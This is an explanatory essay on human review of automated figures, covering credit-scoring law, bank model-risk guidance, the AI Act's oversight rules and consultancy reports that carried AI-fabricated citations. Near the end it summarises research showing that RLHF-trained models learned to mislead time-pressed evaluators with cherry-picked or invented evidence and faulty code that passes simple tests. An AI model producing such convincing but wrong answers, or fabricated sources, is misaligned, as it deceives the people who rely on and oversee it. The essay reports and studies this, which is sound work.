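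The strongest reason to believe the main result is that it matches the 2024 analysis, which covered an almost entirely different set of studies. However, the same researchers designed both analyses, so both could have the same flaw in their method.

### Random samples of house valuations

US regulators have adopted more specific controls for lenders and issuers of mortgage-backed securities that use automated valuation models to value the homes behind mortgages. The rule, published in the Federal Register, took effect on 1 October 2025, according to Mayer Brown's *Mortgage Originators And Secondary Market Participants Take Note* (2025). It would not have covered Zillow Offers' bids, because Zillow Offers was buying homes for itself, not valuing them as mortgage collateral.

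The CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator, lists five aims for the controls that these companies must adopt:

- give good grounds for relying on the estimates
- stop anyone from manipulating the data
- keep conflicts of interest out of the valuation as far as possible
- test and review valuations chosen at random
- obey the laws against discrimination

A lender can check the figures most directly by comparing a random sample of valuations with sale prices or independent appraisals and measuring how far off the model is on average.

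National Mortgage News reported that the rule lets each institution set its own procedures according to its size and risk. Two lenders could therefore both say that they test random samples but measure a model's average error with very different precision. If the model's percentage errors have a standard deviation of 10 points, a random sample of 1,000 homes would give the average error to within about 0.6 points either way, but a sample of 50 only to within about 2.8. The smaller sample could easily miss an average overvaluation of 2%, or $8,000 on a $400,000 home.

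The homes in the sample must also resemble the homes the lender will value. In its annual report, Zillow gives the median error of the Zestimate, its public estimate of home values, as 2.65% for homes listed for sale and 7.26% for other homes. The asking price probably explains much of the gap, since it reflects what the owner and agent think the home is worth. A lender that tested a model on listed homes and then used it for refinancing, where there is no asking price, could expect much larger errors than in its test.

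### Effective challenge

Bank supervisors had an older idea for keeping models in check. The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), a letter known as SR 11-7, calls it "effective challenge": critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and get it changed. The letter's attachment, the Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), explains the three conditions for it. (The OCC supervises national banks.)

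The first condition is incentives, which are stronger when the challengers did not build the model and their pay does not depend on approving it. They also need the technical competence to analyse it and enough influence, through authority and management support, to have problems fixed. A bank can demonstrate influence by pointing to cases in which a challenge led it to change a model or stop some use of it, which is roughly what separates meaningful review from nominal review.

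The Federal Reserve and OCC also warned that a model's users are less likely to challenge a result that benefits them. If Zillow's managers wanted more purchases, they would have been bothered by a model that priced homes too low, but not by one that priced them too high. Users may also think a model is safe because recent results were good. According to the shareholders' complaint, Zillow had announced two consecutive quarters of positive results per home before it decided to override its pricing model.

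The guidance also told banks to "track and analyze override performance". To do this, a bank would record the model's figure, the reviewer's figure and the eventual outcome, then compare how far each figure was from the outcome. The model probably needs revision if overrides are frequent or consistently make the estimates more accurate, while overrides that make them less accurate indicate a problem with the reviewers' judgment.

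A company that buys homes to resell would be missing some of those outcomes. When an analyst lowers an offer and the owner refuses it, the company never resells the home, so it can't tell from its own records whether she was right. The refused offers may include her best decisions. Unless the company looked up what those homes later sold for, it would judge her only on the offers that owners accepted.

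| Control | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Random sample testing | The figures, at the time of the sample |
| Comparing estimates with later outcomes | The figures, after a delay |
| Tracking override performance | The reviewer's changes, and whether the model needs revision |
| Incentives, competence and influence | Whether the reviewer is in a position to do the job |
| Avoiding conflicts of interest | Whether anyone gains from a wrong figure |

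Override tracking is the only check that measures how good the reviewer's changes are, but it gives little information about the wrong estimates she left alone. To check for those, a bank would have to test a random sample of the estimates she approved, or plant errors and see whether she catches them.

On 17 April 2026, the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the 2011 guidance, as the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced. The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, keeps both effective challenge and the comparison of estimates with outcomes. It describes effective challenge in similar terms, citing expertise, independence and enough standing in the organisation to bring about change.

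But the regulators dropped the passage on tracking overrides. They expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They will not criticise a bank merely for failing to follow it, but they can still act if poor control of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks must work out suitable controls for those systems themselves, and the regulators said they planned to ask banks how they use such AI.

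## Credit scores in European law: when human involvement counts, and what people must be told

Bank supervisors can order a lender to fix a bad model, but that does little to help someone the model has already rated a poor risk. European data-protection law gives that person rights, which depend largely on whether a human took part in the decision. Companies therefore have a legal reason to say that someone reviewed a score, and courts have had to decide when such a review counts as human involvement.

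### The SCHUFA judgment

SCHUFA is a German credit agency that tells banks and other companies how creditworthy people are. Its score is the estimated probability that a person will, for example, repay a loan. To calculate it, SCHUFA places the person in a group of people with similar characteristics and assumes that he or she will behave as they did.

A lender refused a loan to a woman known in court as OQ after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to disclose her data and erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her her score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions.

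The EU's highest court, the CJEU, rejected this last argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment. The case concerned Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which applies when a decision is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on someone. The court held that calculating a score is itself such a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the result. According to the German court that had referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the applicant's score was low.

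The CJEU was worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, OQ could not demand an explanation from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA would not officially have made a decision. She could ask the bank, but a bank generally does not know how the agency calculated the score.

The outcome depends on a factual finding about how lenders behave (Verfassungsblog, 2023). The court set no percentage above which a lender draws "strongly" on a score. The same score could therefore count as an automated decision at one bank but not at another that often lends to people with low scores.

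This test measures how much a score influences decisions, not whether the score is right. Suppose a bank receives 100 low scores and refuses 97 of the applicants. The refusal rate would be the same whether its loan officers accepted the scores without checking them or studied every file and agreed with 97 of the scores. A bank whose officers ignored a third of low scores at random could more easily argue that the score did not determine its decisions, though its lending would probably be worse.

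The EDPS suggests treating a system as automated by default when staff rely heavily on its recommendations. It gives the example of police in Durham, England, who began using an algorithm in 2017 to sort suspects by their risk of reoffending. Officers had the final say on custody or rehabilitation, but often followed the algorithm. The suggestion is practical advice about oversight, not an interpretation of the GDPR, but it reaches much the same conclusion as the SCHUFA judgment.

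### Human involvement before and after a decision

The CJEU reads Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if nobody objects, although the article is worded as a right. A company may make a solely automated decision with significant effects only if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. Where the company relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

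Human involvement can therefore matter both when a decision is made and after a complaint. Article 22 does not apply if a person takes a real part in the decision. When it does apply, having someone reconsider the decision after a complaint is a safeguard. Because real participation takes a decision outside Article 22, a company has a reason to appoint a nominal reviewer. If that review counted, the company would avoid the prohibition, and the applicant could lose the right to an explanation that the GDPR gives people for automated decisions.

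The EU's data-protection regulators tried to prevent this in guidelines they adopted in 2017 and revised in 2018. Under the guidelines, a review counts only if it is more than a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. A loan officer whose manager forbids exceptions lacks the authority. If she can make exceptions but sees only a name and a score, she doesn't have the data to tell when to make one, however competent she is.

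The Dutch Data Protection Authority has turned this into questions that organisations can ask about their own procedures. Its *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) draws on scientific research, court decisions and its staff's experience with automated decisions. In the draft, the regulator warned that time pressure or an unclear screen can affect the outcome, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator seeks input on meaningful human intervention in algorithmic decisions*. In the final version, it asks reviewers to consider relevant factors beyond the algorithm's inputs, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*.

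Evidence from Allegheny County supports that last requirement. Call workers there probably resisted wrong scores because they knew things the tool did not. But the credit agency's model may already make good use of everything a loan officer knows about an applicant, and the law could still count her involvement as meaningful.

### Uber's "purely symbolic" review

The best-known ruling against a nominal human review involved Uber drivers. Several sued under the GDPR after Uber deactivated their accounts for alleged fraud. Uber replied that its Risk team in Kraków had investigated each case by hand after the system flagged possible fraud.

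In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber had not shown that the human involvement in its decisions was "much more than a purely symbolic act". The court therefore treated the decisions as solely automated and overturned the lower court on this point, according to Fountain Court (2023), the chambers of a barrister who assisted the drivers. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* gives the same account of the result.

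According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, the court had no examples or numbers of cases in which Uber's Risk team contacted a driver after a temporary block, then used the conversation to decide whether to make the block permanent. Nobody had heard the drivers' side. A company in Uber's position would need to keep records of what its reviewers looked at, whom they spoke to and how often they changed the result.

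Even with such records, Uber would have shown only that people took part. The court did not have to decide whether the fraud signals were usually correct. To find that out, someone would have to thoroughly investigate a random sample of flagged accounts and some unflagged ones.

The Dutch regulator has since imposed a much larger fine on Uber, €824,990,000 in August 2026, for automated deactivations. This is according to *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from CNIL, the French regulator that received the original complaint. The fine covers temporary blocks for suspected fraud and temporary or permanent blocks for low customer ratings. The Dutch regulator found no human intervention in these decisions, so there was no review whose quality it could assess.

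Uber disputes this and plans to appeal, saying it has never automated permanent deactivations, according to Reuters' *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. It also argues that the fine is disproportionate because few drivers were affected. In Europe, 126 drivers lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. The two sides disagree about whether a person made these decisions, and a good log of each case ought to settle that.

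### The UK's test

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with new rules on automated decisions, which took effect in February 2026. Under these rules, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. Credit scoring is a standard example.

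The wording is close to the EU regulators' test, but the consequences are milder. UK companies may generally make significant decisions without human involvement if they tell people about the decision, let them respond to it and contest it, and offer human intervention. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health records. A British lender therefore gains less from a nominal reviewer than a German lender would, because the reviewer would spare the British lender only some safeguards, but would spare the German lender a prohibition.

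The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, addresses the problem of the 97 refusals in its guidance on AI and data protection, which predates the Act. It expects reviewers to weigh and interpret the system's recommendation, look at all the available input data and consider other factors. If they routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its output, their decisions may count as solely automated.

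The most convincing evidence would come from planting wrong scores among the real ones and measuring how many the officer catches. Her written reasons are weaker evidence, because after seeing almost any score she can write plausible reasons for agreeing with it.

The CJEU relied on the finding that low SCHUFA scores nearly always led to refusals, and did not examine what the banks' staff did with the scores. British courts can take the SCHUFA judgment into account but are not bound by it, because it came after the UK left the EU. The UK government can issue regulations specifying that certain arrangements do or do not count as meaningful human involvement, so the test could become more precise, or more lenient, without a new Act.

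### What counts as an explanation

People subject to a solely automated decision can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" under Article 15 of the GDPR. The CJEU settled much of what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit as inadequate.

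Austria's data-protection authority ordered the agency to explain. The agency told CK little more than that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". Yet the score it disclosed to her indicated very good credit, so either the phone company had received a different assessment or something else in the account she received was wrong.

The Vienna court handling the case appointed an expert, who thought that CK needed enough information to check the calculation. His list included:

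- the personal data behind each factor
- the mathematical formula
- the value she received for each factor
- the ranges within which different data led to the same value
- scores produced by the same rule during the six months before and after hers

The last item would have let CK compare her treatment with other people's. With the whole list, she or someone helping her could have recalculated the score and checked whether the agency had applied its rule consistently.

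The CJEU held that CK was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the agency had actually applied, clear enough for her to understand which of her data it had used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither would be concise and intelligible. The agency also could not refuse on the ground that its process was too complicated to explain.

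The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result, though it did not require any particular kind of explanation. Philosophers and computer scientists call this a counterfactual explanation. Suppose everyone starts with 50 points, gains 2 for each year at the same address up to a maximum of 10, and loses 15 for a recent unpaid bill. The phone company requires 45. A customer with one year at her address and a recent unpaid bill scores 50 + 2 − 15 = 37, so the company turns her down.

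The agency could truthfully tell her that she would have passed without the unpaid bill, with 52 points, or that she would have passed after four more years at the same address, with exactly 45. The first explanation sounds like ordinary prudence, but the second might make her ask why people who move house are a bad risk. An agency that can choose between true explanations therefore has an interest in giving the less awkward one.

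The agency can produce such explanations without understanding the model, by changing one input, running the model again and seeing whether the result changes. CK could use the explanation to correct a wrong entry or to argue that a factor is unfair. But she could not learn from it whether people with her score fail to pay. For that, she would need the repayment records of many other customers.

The explanation must also describe the calculation that was actually used. The CJEU held that if the assessment sent to the phone company differed from the one disclosed to CK, the agency had to explain how it had reached the one it sent. A clear explanation of a different score might have satisfied CK without explaining the refusal.

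According to Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM*, the Dutch regulator's draft distinguishes general explanations of a decision-making process from specific explanations of a particular person's case. A general explanation can go on a website before anyone applies, but by itself it would not have helped CK discover that the score she was shown did not match the refusal.

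### Trade secrets

SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet both cited trade secrets when people asked how they had calculated a score. They have good reason to keep their formulas secret, since competitors could copy them and applicants could learn to game them. The expert's list in CK's case raised another difficulty, because other people's scores are their personal data.

If a company believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret or someone else's data, the CJEU requires it to give the information to the data-protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the applicant may see. Austrian law had generally denied access whenever it would endanger a trade secret, but the CJEU ruled that a country may not fix the outcome in advance. In the Uber case, the Amsterdam court likewise did not accept trade secrets as a reason to withhold information needed to explain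 the decisions, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam court of appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

This arrangement lets someone independent check a figure that the public cannot. It works only if the authority or court has people who can examine a scoring model, or can hire them as the Vienna court did. It is also slow. An Austrian court first ruled in CK's favour in October 2019, and the CJEU's judgment came more than five years later.

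### Article 14 of the AI Act, clause by clause

The EU's AI Act adds duties for the companies that build and use AI systems. It classes AI systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those that detect financial fraud. Article 14 sets conditions for human oversight of high-risk systems. The table lists these conditions, with my own example of what each could mean for a bank that uses a credit score.

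| Clause | Condition | Example for a bank |
|---|---|---|
| 14(1) | The design lets people oversee the system effectively while it is in use | A screen that shows the score alongside the applicant's file |
| 14(2) | Oversight aims to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including from foreseeable misuse | Looking for discrimination as well as bad loans |
| 14(3) | Measures suit the risk, the system's autonomy and its context; the provider builds them in or specifies them for the user | A division of checks between the score's supplier and the bank |
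| 14(4)(a) | Overseers can understand the system's abilities and limits, and detect anomalies | Known error rates for people with short credit histories |
| 14(4)(b) | They can stay aware of automation bias | Training, or forming a view before seeing the score |
| 14(4)(c) | They can interpret the output correctly | A statement of how many people with this score default |
| 14(4)(d) | They can disregard, override or reverse the output, or not use the system | Authority to lend despite a low score |
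| 14(4)(e) | They can intervene or stop the system safely | A way to suspend scoring when a data source fails |
| 14(5) | For remote biometric identification, two competent people separately confirm a match, with some exceptions | Does not apply to credit scores |

Most of these conditions concern what the system and its supplier must make possible. Article 26 also requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Neither article sets a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, so a bank could meet every condition in the table with loan officers who notice one wrong score in ten.

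Clause 14(4)(b) is especially modest, because people can know about automation bias and still follow a wrong answer. Clause 14(4)(c) can backfire if the bank relies on simple explanations. The EDPS describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressant treatments with a model's recommendations. When a recommendation was wrong and came with a limited but easily understood explanation, their choices were significantly less accurate.

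Only clause 14(5) requires a particular procedure, in which two people check the result separately. The legislators could have required something similar when a credit score leads to a refusal, but it would have been costly because lenders score far more people than the police identify by face.

These duties do not yet apply. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that the change took effect in July. Until December 2027, people refused credit in the EU must rely mainly on the GDPR.

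Article 86 of the AI Act will also fill part of the gap that Article 22 leaves. It will let someone significantly affected by a decision based on a high-risk system's output ask the organisation to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies even when the decision is not solely automated, so a lender could not avoid it by adding a reviewer, nominal or otherwise.

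### Conditions the law cannot easily supply

The EDPS adopts conditions for effective oversight from Sterz and colleagues, and some are easier to legislate for than others. Article 14 covers the overseer's means of intervening and access to information fairly closely. Her freedom to override the system is harder to legislate for, because it depends as much on the workplace as on the software.

From 2014 to 2019, Poland's public employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much help they received. Advisers had formal authority to change the category, but they had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers also discouraged or banned changes because they feared scrutiny from above. An inspector who looked only at the software might have found a working override function and missed these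 obstacles.

The overseer's motivation is even harder to write into law. Australia's Robodebt scheme compared tax records with the income that welfare recipients had reported, and sent debt notices when the two differed. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but management set targets for how many they issued. According to the EDPS, many staff had the power and understanding to stop the notices but processed them without proper review.

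### The Joint Research Centre's experiment

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would correct a discriminatory system. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment, in which 1,400 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions. Some received no AI recommendations, some received them from an ordinary system that discriminated, and others received them from a system designed to be fair.

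According to the EDPS's summary, participants were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones. Gaudeul and colleagues concluded that human oversight did not prevent discrimination when people used the ordinary system. Decisions made with the fair system were less biased by gender, but participants' own biases still affected them.

For example, suppose an unfair system recommends a man for 60% of jobs and a fair one for 50%. Reviewers follow either system 70% of the time and otherwise pick men and women equally. Men then get 57% of the jobs with the unfair system (0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 50%) and 50% with the fair one. The reviewers reduced the unfair system's imbalance from 10 percentage points to 7 without detecting the unfairness. They did so only by sometimes ignoring the advice, which would have reduced the effect of good advice just as much.

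The researchers then held interviews and workshops, in which participants tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness, whether the company had stated those interests or they had only inferred them. Participants also wanted guidance on when to override the AI. This suggests that telling loan officers to watch for discrimination will do little if the bank also judges them on how many loans go bad.

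Because the participants were professionals, the result is more relevant to lending than Green and Chen's experiments with people recruited online, but it is still limited evidence about accuracy in general. Discrimination is often a pattern across many cases, and a reviewer who sees one application at a time may be unable to notice it. A wrong income or somebody else's unpaid bill would be easier to spot in a single file. To detect discrimination, the bank would do better to compare refusal and default rates across groups than to rely on its loan officers.

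### Green's critique of oversight rules

Ben Green, who ran the risk-score experiments with Chen, argues that laws of this kind can do harm. In his 2022 article *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, he examined 41 policies from around the world. Some restrict solely automated decisions, some require officials to keep their discretion, and others require human input to be meaningful.

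His first objection is that people mostly cannot do what these policies ask of them. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in 1983. According to the EDPS, she pointed out that organisations automate a task because the machine does it better than the operator, then ask the operator to check the machine.

In-Mind illustrates the difficulty with the example of an AI tool that diagnoses 90% of patients correctly and doctors who diagnose 80% correctly. If their mistakes are independent, then among 100 patients, only the tool is right about 18 and only the doctor is right about 8. A doctor who overrode the tool in all 26 cases would correct 8 mistakes and make 18 new ones.

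Green's second objection follows from the first. If reviewers cannot catch the errors, requiring a review makes a flawed algorithm look safe enough to use. The agency can feel justified in adopting it, and the company that sold it can point out that a person made the final decision. When something goes wrong, the reviewer gets the blame, though she had little control over the algorithm or her working conditions. Robodebt fits this description fairly well, since the law could have required staff to do more review without changing the targets that made them skip it.

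He would therefore move the main safeguard from the individual reviewer to the institution, in two stages. First, an agency would have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and provide evidence that any human oversight it proposes works. The public would then review that justification, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only after democratic approval. If tests showed that officials could not detect the algorithm's mistakes, the agency could not cite their presence to justify using it.

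Other researchers accept much of the evidence but are more hopeful. An In-Mind article by researchers who study oversight calls the AI Act's approach "at best, empirically naïve". But they think organisations can make oversight useful if they first decide what it is for, such as catching errors or giving people someone to appeal to, and then design the system, training and working conditions around that purpose. The EDPS similarly treats oversight as one safeguard among several, and warns organisations not to use it to excuse a system that performs badly.

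The Allegheny County study gives this reply some support, because experienced staff with information of their own resisted many wrong scores. The Joint Research Centre's result supports Green. Both sides can be right about different jobs, so a bank should test its own reviewers on its own scores. Green and his critics would probably agree on that, but Green would make the agency wait for the results, while his critics would mostly let it improve the oversight as it goes.

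Green wrote his proposal for governments, and it does not fit private lenders neatly because their customers do not vote on their scoring models. The AI Act requires some of what he proposed. Under Article 27, before using a high-risk system to assess people's credit, a bank must examine its likely effects on their fundamental rights, describe its oversight measures and notify a regulator of the results. The bank does not have to show that its loan officers catch mistakes.

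## Consultants' reports and a court's damages calculation: figures that passed expert sign-off

A client who pays an expert witness or a consulting firm is partly paying for a professional's name on the result, but the name reveals little about what the professional checked. Between 2024 and 2026, a New York court, an Australian government department and the readers of a Canadian study received work under experts' names that contained errors someone could have found in minutes or hours.

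### Matter of Weber: a chatbot as the reviewer

Schopf (2024) ruled in *Matter of Weber*, a family dispute over a trust in Saratoga County, New York. The beneficiary, Owen Weber, claimed that his aunt, the trustee, should have sold a house in the Bahamas years earlier. His expert witness, Charles Ranson, estimated the trust's loss by assuming that a sale in 2004 would have brought in $250,000 after costs and calculating what that sum would have grown to in a Vanguard index fund.

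Ranson, who charged $770 an hour, testified that he had cross-checked his calculations with Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot. Here the AI system reviewed a person's figure, which is the reverse of the usual arrangement. He could not recall what he had asked Copilot, name its sources or explain how it reached an answer.

Judge Schopf himself asked Copilot, on three court computers, what $250,000 invested in the fund at the end of 2004 would have been worth at the end of January 2021. The answers were $949,070.97, $948,209.63 and a little over $951,000. They were within about 0.3% of each other, but Schopf thought that any variation cast doubt on Copilot as a source of evidence.

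Even if Copilot had given the same answer all three times, it could have been wrong. To check the figure, someone would multiply $250,000 by one plus the fund's return for each year in turn. Copilot's first answer implies an average return of about 8.6% a year, which anyone could compare with the fund's published record.

The estimate would have been wrong even with perfect arithmetic. Ranson counted growth from the end of 2004, but Schopf found that the trust became responsible for the house only in January 2008. At a steady 8.6% a year, the later start would cut Copilot's first answer by about $213,000, roughly 75 times the spread between its three answers. Ranson also did not account for the $485,000 from the actual sale in 2022. Anyone who compared his assumptions with the trust's records would have caught both mistakes, but Copilot could have confirmed the growth of the $250,000 without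 revealing either.

Schopf rejected the figures on these ordinary grounds. He had already found that Weber had not proved any wrongdoing by his aunt, so the outcome did not depend on Copilot. But he also held that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence before they introduce it, and that it should go through a Frye hearing. In such a hearing, a New York court decides whether experts in the field generally accept a method. Ranson insisted that his field accepted Copilot, but could not name a supporting publication.

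Goldman, in *Expert Witness Used Generative AI to Prepare His Report*, thinks the court needed no special rule for AI. An expert who calculates returns in a spreadsheet probably has to hand over the spreadsheet, and one who asks a chatbot should likewise disclose the question. This is sensible, but the other side can rerun a spreadsheet and get the same number, whereas even the exact question put to Copilot would not have been enough to reproduce Ranson's check.

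### Deloitte's assurance review

Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte in December 2024 to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, an IT system that automatically penalises jobseekers. The contract was worth A$439,000, according to Storyboard18's *Deloitte to repay Australian govt over flawed $440,000 report aided by AI* (2025). Deloitte delivered the final report under its own name on 4 July 2025.

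Emails that the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) later released show that one of its officials had checked the footnote links. Three days before delivery, she sent Deloitte a list of broken ones, described as "formatting issues". The books and articles that turned out not to exist had no links, so she would have had to look up their titles, for example in the publisher's catalogue.

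In August, an academic who studied welfare alerted a journalist at the Australian Financial Review. Lisa Burton Crawford, cited as the author of two books, confirmed that neither existed. Deloitte proposed to tell the newspaper that "a few titles did not fully match the corresponding sources" and assured the department that the errors were only in the footnotes and reference list.

Five days later, the journalist asked about a quotation that Deloitte's report attributed to a federal judge. The report cited paragraphs 25 and 26 of a court order, but the order had no such paragraphs and did not contain the quotation.

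In a letter of 2 September, released by the Department of Finance (2025), Deloitte said its staff had used generative AI to shorten a summary of that court case and to complete and format citations. It said the staff had been trained to review all outputs against the source materials and had reviewed these outputs before using them, but that "not all" the errors were found. A reviewer who had followed the training would have looked for Crawford's books and not found them.

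Deloitte maintained throughout that its substantive findings were unaffected. It replaced six citations of a non-existent book, which gave various page ranges, with citations of a single chapter in a real book. Deloitte also had interviews and the department's documents to rely on, so its findings may well be sound. But if a claim stays the same after its source turns out not to exist, it was never based on that source, and the footnote gave readers no reason to believe it.

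The department then checked the references line by line. In the shorter of Deloitte's two reports, it flagged 13 of 45 entries, some for small faults such as a wrong date. It still missed at least one error, marking two citations of the same article by Terry Carney as accurate in its tables although one placed the article in the *Monash University Law Review* and the other in the *UNSW Law Journal Forum*.

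That shorter report, Deloitte's *Targeted Compliance Framework Statement of Assurance* (2025), also contains a numerical error that remained after the corrections of 26 September. Deloitte wrote that about 194,670 people had their payments suspended in the last quarter of 2024, or 48,667 a month on average. A quarter has three months, so the average should be 64,890. Dividing by four gives Deloitte's number. It made the same mistake with demerit points, giving 48,228 a month instead of 64,305. Nothing indicates whether a person or an AI system did the division. A reviewer with a calculator could have found the error in seconds, but people checking references had no reason to look for it.

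Deloitte stated in the document that its work was advisory and did not follow Australia's auditing and assurance standards, although the title included the word "assurance". It also said that it had not independently verified the literature it cited unless it noted otherwise.

In a short notice on its page for the final report of the *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025), the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations announced "a small number of corrections to references and footnotes". The news site Region counted more than a dozen errors removed and noted that the new version appeared on a Friday before a long weekend. Deloitte agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. In February 2026 the department replaced the final report again to make further corrections.

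### EY Canada's two $200 billion figures

In late 2025, EY Canada published *Points of Attack*, a 44-page study of fraud in loyalty schemes such as air miles. It credited two partners and a senior manager. In May 2026, GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* listed the study's faults.

In the executive summary, EY valued the world's loyalty points at $200 billion and wrote that 30–50% of them go unused, which would be $60 billion to $100 billion. On page 10, however, EY valued the unused points alone at $200 billion. At the same rates, all loyalty points would then be worth $400 billion to $667 billion. A reviewer could have noticed the contradiction without consulting any other source.

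EY listed a different source for each version. The first was a Forbes article that GPTZero could not find, although a real Forbes article from 2020 uses the phrase "$200 billion loyalty economy". The second was a McKinsey report that apparently never existed. GPTZero traced the citation to a post that a small financial technology site had published six months earlier, so EY's study may have repeated someone else's invention.

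Other statistics changed between pages. Page 6 gives an 89% rise in loyalty fraud since 2019, while page 11 gives the same rise between 2018 and 2019. GPTZero found that a real index partly supported the page 11 version, so opening the source would have resolved the discrepancy.

GPTZero judged 16 of the study's 27 references to be hallucinated and 72% of its text to be AI-written, according to Consulting.ca's *EY Canada takes down study after apparent AI hallucinations* (2026). GPTZero sells an AI detector and a citation checker, so it benefits from finding such cases. It also counted some dead links as hallucinated, though it acknowledged that the pages might once have existed. The contradictory market figures are better evidence because anyone with a copy of the study can confirm the contradiction.

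EY does not seem to have claimed any particular review of this study. *The human in the loop* (Hobson, 2026) quotes the firm's statement, which refers to "an organisation-wide commitment to the responsible use of AI". *EY withdraws AI-generated cybersecurity report after fabricated citations found* (National Technology News) reports that the firm took the study down and said it was examining how it had been approved. By then, an article in the Canberra Times had cited the study and more than 60 Australian newspapers had carried it. GPTZero also found three chatbots repeating the study's claims. Removing the study did not correct any of these copies.

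### Why fluent work passes

Readers usually judge a document partly by signs of care, such as exact figures and page references. These used to be reasonable evidence because a writer who gave a page number had probably opened the book, but a language model can produce a page number without consulting the book.

Training may make the problem worse. Developers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards models for answers that people rate highly. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested a side effect of this training in their 2024 paper *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They asked people to judge a model's answers from before and after the training, with three to ten minutes for each answer. The model answered questions about long passages and wrote short programs.

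The training made the answers more convincing but not more likely to be correct. On the reading task, people accepted 41% of wrong answers before the training and 65% after it. On the programming task, they accepted 30% of wrong programs before and 48% after. The trained model gave cherry-picked or invented evidence for wrong answers, and wrote faulty programs that still passed the simple tests people tried.

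Nobody intended to make the model misleading. If people approve an answer because it looks right, the training rewards looking right, which is easier than being right when the reviewer is short of time. Wen and colleagues used small models that are now old and deliberately gave people little time, so their figures are not estimates for current systems. The incentive remains wherever developers reward approval without checking whether the approved answers are true.

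A written rationale can have a similar effect even when nobody trained the model to persuade. In a field experiment first reported in 2024, Jacqueline Lane of Harvard Business School and colleagues had 228 evaluators make 3,002 screening decisions on 48 early-stage proposals for a global health competition. Some evaluators worked alone, some saw an AI system's recommendation to pass or reject each proposal, and some saw the recommendation with a written explanation.

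Lane and colleagues report in the 2025 version of *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox* that evaluators with AI help were 19 percentage points more likely to agree with the AI's recommendation, especially when it was to reject. Explanations increased this deference but did not improve the decisions. With or without explanations, evaluators with AI help still chose better than people working alone, judged by later in-depth expert assessments. Following a good recommendation is often sensible, but a reviewer can find an explanation persuasive without testing it.

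### AI critics

If reviewers miss errors in fluent work, another AI system might point them out. To test this, Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to criticise computer code, partly by having people plant bugs for it to find (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024). The model caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did, and it found hundreds of errors in training examples that people had rated "flawless".

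The critic sometimes reported bugs that did not exist, which could lead a reviewer to introduce errors into correct work. People working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and raised fewer false alarms. For a consulting report, a critic could list suspicious references and a person could look each one up. A false alarm would then take a few minutes to check and would not introduce an error.

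Later experiments suggest that what a critic shows reviewers affects how accurately they judge. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Rishub Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind had people check factual claims with an AI assistant. People relied on the assistant too much when it displayed its own verdict, confidence and explanation. They did better when it showed only the search results and evidence it had found. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Salman Rahman and colleagues found that people judged COVID-19 claims more accurately after two AI advisers argued opposite sides than after hearing from a single adviser.

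These results are fairly consistent. A reviewer benefits from material she can inspect, or from someone arguing the other side, but not from a second confident opinion. Each combination still needs testing.

### Minutes to draft, hours to check

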